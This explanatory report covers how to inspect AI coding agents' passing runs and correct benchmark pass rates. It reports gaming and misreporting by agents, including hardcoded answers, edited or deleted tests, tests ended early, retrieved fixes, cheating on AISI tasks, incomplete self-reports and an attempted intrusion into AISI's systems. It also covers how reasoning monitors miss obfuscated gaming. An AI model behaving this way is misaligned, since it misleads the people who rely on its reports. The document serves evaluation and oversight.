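Agents often submit tests with their code, and these tests can make a patch look well checked. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files that five coding agents had submitted to public projects. They found that 80.2% of these sets contained no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a result exists.

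The 80% figure can include useful tests, because the researchers searched only the lines that an agent had added. A small edit to a file full of good assertions could therefore count as having none. Among newly created files, which avoid this problem, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, and newer agents may well do better.

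The classification is itself a text check, so it can misjudge assertions. It counts any assertion that compares a value as strong, so `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` would count as strong even though `return 2` passes it. The login tests would count as weak because they contain only true-or-false assertions such as `assert not can_log_in(...)`.

Running the tests on broken code gives better evidence. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 tasks that asked them to write tests for existing code. Each agent's tests had to pass on the working code and fail once a stub replaced the relevant code.

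One task concerned `handle_mail_rule`, a function in the document manager paperless-ngx that processes incoming email. The stub replaced its whole body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had chosen to test messages that somebody had already read, where the function has nothing to do. In outline, its test checked:

```python
assert result == 0
assert call_count == 0
assert len(messages) == 2
```

All three lines are also true if the function does nothing, so the test passed on the stub. The reference tests use cases where the function has to change something. In one, it must delete two of the three messages in a mailbox.

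Raghavendra and colleagues found the same pattern in other failures by the top models. The tests ran a lot of code but had weak assertions, and they rarely checked what the code should not do or what should stay the same. A model judge also graded the tests against an expert checklist, including whether they covered all the required cases. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool did best, meeting all the mandatory requirements in 44% of attempts. Most models passed the stub trial more often than the checklist. This is expected, because a test can detect that a function is missing and still miss most of the ways it could go wrong.

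A team can run the stub trial on any patch that comes with its own tests by keeping the tests and removing the code they are supposed to check. If the tests still pass, they are no evidence that the code works. Even tests that fail on the stub may require the wrong behaviour. Banik and colleagues cite experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that matched what the code did, including its bugs. Such a test fails on the stub and passes on the faulty code, so someone still has to compare the expected values with the ticket.

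## Inspecting passing runs and estimating true success

A pass can hide wrong code or cheating, and most methods of inspection are good at detecting only one of them. Suppose four agents submit a median function. The visible test is `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`, and the held-out tests include lists of even length:

| Submission | Held-out tests | Model judge looking for gaming | Check for edited test files |
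|---|---|---|---|
| `return 2` | refuse it | flags it | finds nothing |
| The middle item of the sorted list, which is wrong for even lengths | refuse it | probably sees an honest mistake | finds nothing |
| The largest item, with the visible test changed to expect 3 | refuse it | flags it if it can see the edit | flags it |
| A correct function, from an agent that then deleted the test file | accept it | depends on its instructions | flags it |

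### Comparing the checks on contest problems

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared these three methods with human review. The researchers gave agents 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each in a folder with the problem, a file for the solution, the visible test cases and the script that runs them. The agents could read, edit and run everything in the folder, and had ten minutes. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

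The agents tested were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. On review, seven of these were gaming, such as writing expected answers into the code, and three were shortcuts that don't work in general. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. The held-out tests correctly rejected those four, but counting every such failure as gaming would have mislabelled them.

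Three of Claude Code's solutions used a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem and still passed every test, including the held-out ones. The held-out cases were a random subset of the original cases, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones. SpecBench's held-out tests are less likely to share the visible tests' gaps because they combine features that the visible tests check separately.

The check for edited files flagged six submissions, all from Gemini. In five, the agent had deleted the test script after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up. In the other, it had changed the script after a failed run. All six solutions were correct, so the check found no false passes here. It's still worth running, because it takes almost no effort and the Claude models in ImpossibleBench gamed tests mostly by editing them. But it can't detect gaming that leaves the test files unchanged.

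The model judge, GPT-5, received the problem and the final code but not the tests. On problems with sound tests, it missed no known case of gaming by Codex or Claude Code and raised one false alarm. It did worse on nine problems with faulty tests, missing two cases and raising two false alarms. Both misses were programs that matched an incorrect test. Without seeing the test, it is hard to tell such a program from one with an ordinary mistake. Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judge is highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests add little.

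The evidence for this strong conclusion is thin. The judge's results include only 12 cases of gaming, and the breakdown by agent suggests that only about four involved problems with sound tests. A judge that misses 40% of cases would still catch all four about 13% of the time. The researchers also reviewed mainly the submissions that some check had flagged, so they would probably have counted gaming that no check detected as honest work.

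Contest problems are also unusually easy to judge, because the problem statement is exact and the whole solution is one short file. In a large project, the evidence may be outside the patch or in how several files work together, as with the data table whose demo page bypassed the library. Zhong and colleagues found that model judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems. Ten minutes may also be too short for an agent to realise that it can't solve a problem and look for another way to pass.

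EvilGenie (Gabor et al.) compares its results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on more complex tasks. The judges in both studies missed about 17% of the gaming, but METR's wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with 1% in EvilGenie. METR found gaming in 18 of 789 runs. At METR's error rates, a judge would flag about 15 of those 18 runs and about 35 honest ones. Only 30% of its flags would be right, so someone still has to read the flagged runs.

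Judges also tend to find what their instructions describe. Adams and colleagues traced Poolside's sudden gain on SWE-bench Pro to answers in the git history, and found more kinds of cheating after they fixed that leak. Their judges work well on known kinds, so the team also keeps reading samples of runs to look for new ones.

### Asking a model whether the patch works

A judge that looks only for gaming will let honest mistakes through, so a team might ask it whether the patch does what the task requires. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested this with six models on runs by GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench tasks. The official tests had rejected 101 of the 154 runs, most often because the patch left something out. One Django task was to reject any value other than `True` or `False`. In outline, the agent wrote:

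```python
if value not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError("must be True or False")
```

Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so this code accepts 1. The patch changes the right place and includes its own test, so the fault is easy to overlook.

In an initial set of 32 runs, GPT-4.1 rejected 27% of the faulty submissions when given only the patch. The researchers then gave it a structured summary of the requirements and of work that might be missing, without checking whether that work was actually missing. It rejected 91% of the faulty submissions but also 86% of the acceptable ones. The summary had made it more likely to reject any patch but hardly better at telling good patches from bad ones. On the remaining 122 runs, it rejected 69% of the faulty submissions and 62% of the acceptable ones.

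GPT-4.1 classified all 122 correctly when it could see the official test results. Those results also defined the correct answers, so this shows only that the model can use a reliable test result when it has one. Guo and colleagues present this score as an upper limit, since nobody has official tests for new work.

They also had a model write new tests, and kept a test only if it failed on the old code. Of the patches that failed such a test, 82% were faulty, so a failure was useful evidence. Only 30% of the patches that passed were acceptable, compared with about 26% of all submissions in that set, so a pass was almost no evidence that a patch was acceptable.

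These results don't show how well a model can find false passes, because the labels came from the official tests. A faulty patch that passed those tests was labelled acceptable, so a reviewer who noticed the fault would have been marked wrong. Methods like TestJack address false passes more directly, because the model has to support its verdict with a test that a person can check against the task.

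### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this sometimes reveals a trick that is hard to see in the code. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) found that having one model read another's reasoning on coding tasks could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), one of the tricks was to end the tests early so that the run looked like a pass. A monitor that saw only the actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

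The method depends on the agent continuing to write such things down, and training can change that. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

- Words associated with gaming became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
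- Features of the solutions that are associated with gaming became 26% more common.
- The share of gaming that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning could have shown an improvement while the behaviour got worse. Suppose the model gamed 100 tasks at the start of training and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. It would have mentioned the gaming in about 89 cases at the start and 80 at the end. A count of those mentions would have fallen by 10%, while the unmentioned cases rose from about 11 to 46.

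Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The model mentioned gaming about as often at the end of that run as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run wasn't part of any production model, and a single small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But the result is a good reason not to train against reasoning that a monitor needs to read.

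Even without any such penalty, a model's reasoning may not mention its cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts any action outside those rules as cheating if it serves as a shortcut to the goal. A model judge read the full record of each run. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives cheating rates for five models, with 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

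Models often didn't reason about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the judge may have missed cases.

### Asking the agent

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, so the answers don't measure honesty alone.

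It may help to ask the agent for facts that can be checked against the log and the code, such as which files it opened and which requirements it didn't finish. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had created on purpose. An admitted omission is therefore worth following up, but a report that admits none isn't evidence that the work is complete.

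Logs recorded outside the agent don't depend on what the agent reports. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an external service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. Poolside has started logging its agents' network requests for similar reasons. Such logs can show that an agent fetched an answer or attacked the harness, but not that an ordinary patch is wrong.

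### What human reviewers find

Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody thought to test, but they may also reject working code for other reasons. METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 shows why it matters to record the reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, and none was ready to merge.

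Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and most of the faults in those four had little to do with the program's behaviour:

| Fault | Passing submissions with this fault |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect core functionality | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or similar problems | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 of 4 |

Only the first row counts towards false passes as this report uses the term. That is one case in a sample of four, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. The other faults still take work to fix. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing submission ready, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers spent on the average task.

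METR's March 2026 study, in which project maintainers rejected roughly half of the passing patches, was much larger. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. To measure the maintainers' strictness, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers.

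The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as strict with agents' patches as with human ones. They might object more often to an agent's unfamiliar style, or they might recognise an old human patch. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. The scores were still only about half the test scores, so minor objections probably don't explain the whole gap.

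Maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. The mix of reasons varied between models, which an overall acceptance rate would not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also had faults in core functionality. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

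### Running the agent again without the answers

Inspection can show that an agent looked up a known fix, but not whether it could have solved the task without it. Jain, whose company Cursor sells coding agents, tested this by rerunning benchmarks in a stricter harness. It removes the git history before the agent starts and blocks the network, except for approved sites that host software packages. These are some of the pass rates on SWE-bench Multilingual:

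| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard harness but by only 6 in the strict one. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model had the largest drop in the study on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

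The drop measures how much the agent gained from retrieving answers, not how many wrong patches the tests accept, since both harnesses use the same tests. The strict score can still include false passes and fixes that the model remembers from training. The approved sites may also leak answers, because they host later versions of public projects. Adams and colleagues saw agents search such sites for solutions.

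Subtracting every pass that used a retrieved answer would underestimate true success. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes, or about 55% of all tasks, so subtracting them would leave a score of 32%. But it scored 73.0% in the strict harness, so it could probably solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix without doing so.

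### Correcting a pass rate

None of these methods finds every false pass, but a team can use a reviewed sample to estimate how many there are. The earlier formula for the pass rate was q = cs + (1 − c)f, where s and f are the chances that a correct and an incorrect attempt pass. Solving it for c, the true success rate, gives

c = (q − f) / (s − f).

With q = 0.70, s = 0.95 and f = 0.25, this is 0.45 / 0.70, or about 64%. In 1,000 attempts, the numbers would be:

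| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 611 | 32 | 643 |
| Incorrect | 89 | 268 | 357 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It can move a score in either direction. With the same pass rate of 70%:

| s | f | True success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 50% |
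| 0.75 | 0.05 | 93% |

In the last row, the tests reject a quarter of the correct work, so the agent's true success rate is much higher than its score. If the formula gives a negative number or one above 100%, either s and f are wrong for that agent and those tasks, or the sample was too small. If s and f are nearly equal, the test hardly distinguishes correct work from incorrect, and no correction can make the score useful.

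### Estimating s and f from a reviewed sample

To estimate s and f, someone has to review failing runs as well as passing ones. Suppose a team has 1,000 runs, of which 700 passed. It reviews 100 passing runs and 60 failing runs, chosen at random, and finds that 13 of the passes are incorrect and 6 of the failures are correct. Scaled up to all the runs:

- Incorrect passes: 13% of 700 = 91
- Correct passes: 700 − 91 = 609
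- Correct failures: 10% of 300 = 30
- Incorrect failures: 300 − 30 = 270

So f = 91 / (91 + 270), or about 25%, and s = 609 / (609 + 30), or about 95%.

The 13% is the share of passes that are incorrect, while f is the share of incorrect attempts that pass. The two are easy to confuse, and using 0.13 as f in the formula would give a true success rate of about 70%, as if the test needed no correction.

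The same mistake is possible with s. In METR's study, maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task (3.7%). That figure is a share of the failures, so it doesn't mean that s is 96.3%. If 3.7% of the 300 failing runs in the example were correct, that would be 11 runs, and s would be 609 / 620, or 98%.

The team can find the true success rate for these 1,000 runs without s and f by adding the correct runs that passed the tests and the correct runs that failed them, which gives 609 + 30 = 639, or 64%. The formula is useful when the team later runs the same agent on similar tasks and wants to correct the new pass rate without another review.

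With a sample of this size, the 64% is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and f could be from about 17% to 35%. If the team reviewed only 20 passes and found 3 incorrect, the true success rate could be from about 48% to 69%. If it found no incorrect patches among 30 passes, up to about 10% of all passes could still be incorrect.

These ranges assume that the runs are independent and that the reviewers are always right. Runs on the same task share its tests, so ten runs on each of ten tasks give a less precise estimate of f than one run on each of 100. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 5% of correct patches, only about 8% of the passes in the example would actually be incorrect, not 13%, and the true success rate would be about 67%, even without adjusting for the failing runs.

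A team can reduce these errors by having reviewers show an input on which the patch does something the task rules out, and by recording complaints about style separately. It can also mix in patches it knows to be correct, as METR did with human patches, to see how often reviewers reject good work. Runs that a model judge has flagged are worth reading too, but the team should not add them to the random sample, because they are more likely to be bad than the rest.

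### Why each model needs its own estimate

Two agents can have different values of f on the same tests, because they make different mistakes. The counts in EvilGenie make it possible to work out f for each agent's visible tests, on the 145 problems with sound tests:

| Agent | Incorrect submissions | Passed the visible tests | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 84 | 9 | 11% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 33 | 2 | 6% |
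| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 1 | 2% |

Claude Code wrote many more shortcut solutions than the others, and some of them passed. The counts are small, so chance could explain part of the difference. But differences in f can matter a lot. If two models each pass 70% of their tasks with s = 0.95, but f is 0.10 for one and 0.40 for the other, their true success rates are 71% and 55%.

The agent's settings may also matter. Opus 4.8's score dropped by 3.8 to 9.1 points in Cursor's strict harness, depending on its effort setting. Those drops come from retrieved answers, but more effort could also change how often an agent finds a gap in the tests. Training against the tests can change f even more, as in the earlier worked example.

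A team that switches to a new model should therefore review a new sample, even if the tests haven't changed. Until then, it could report a range. If f was between 0.10 and 0.40 for earlier models, and the new model falls within the same range, a pass rate of 70% would mean a true success rate of 55% to 71%.
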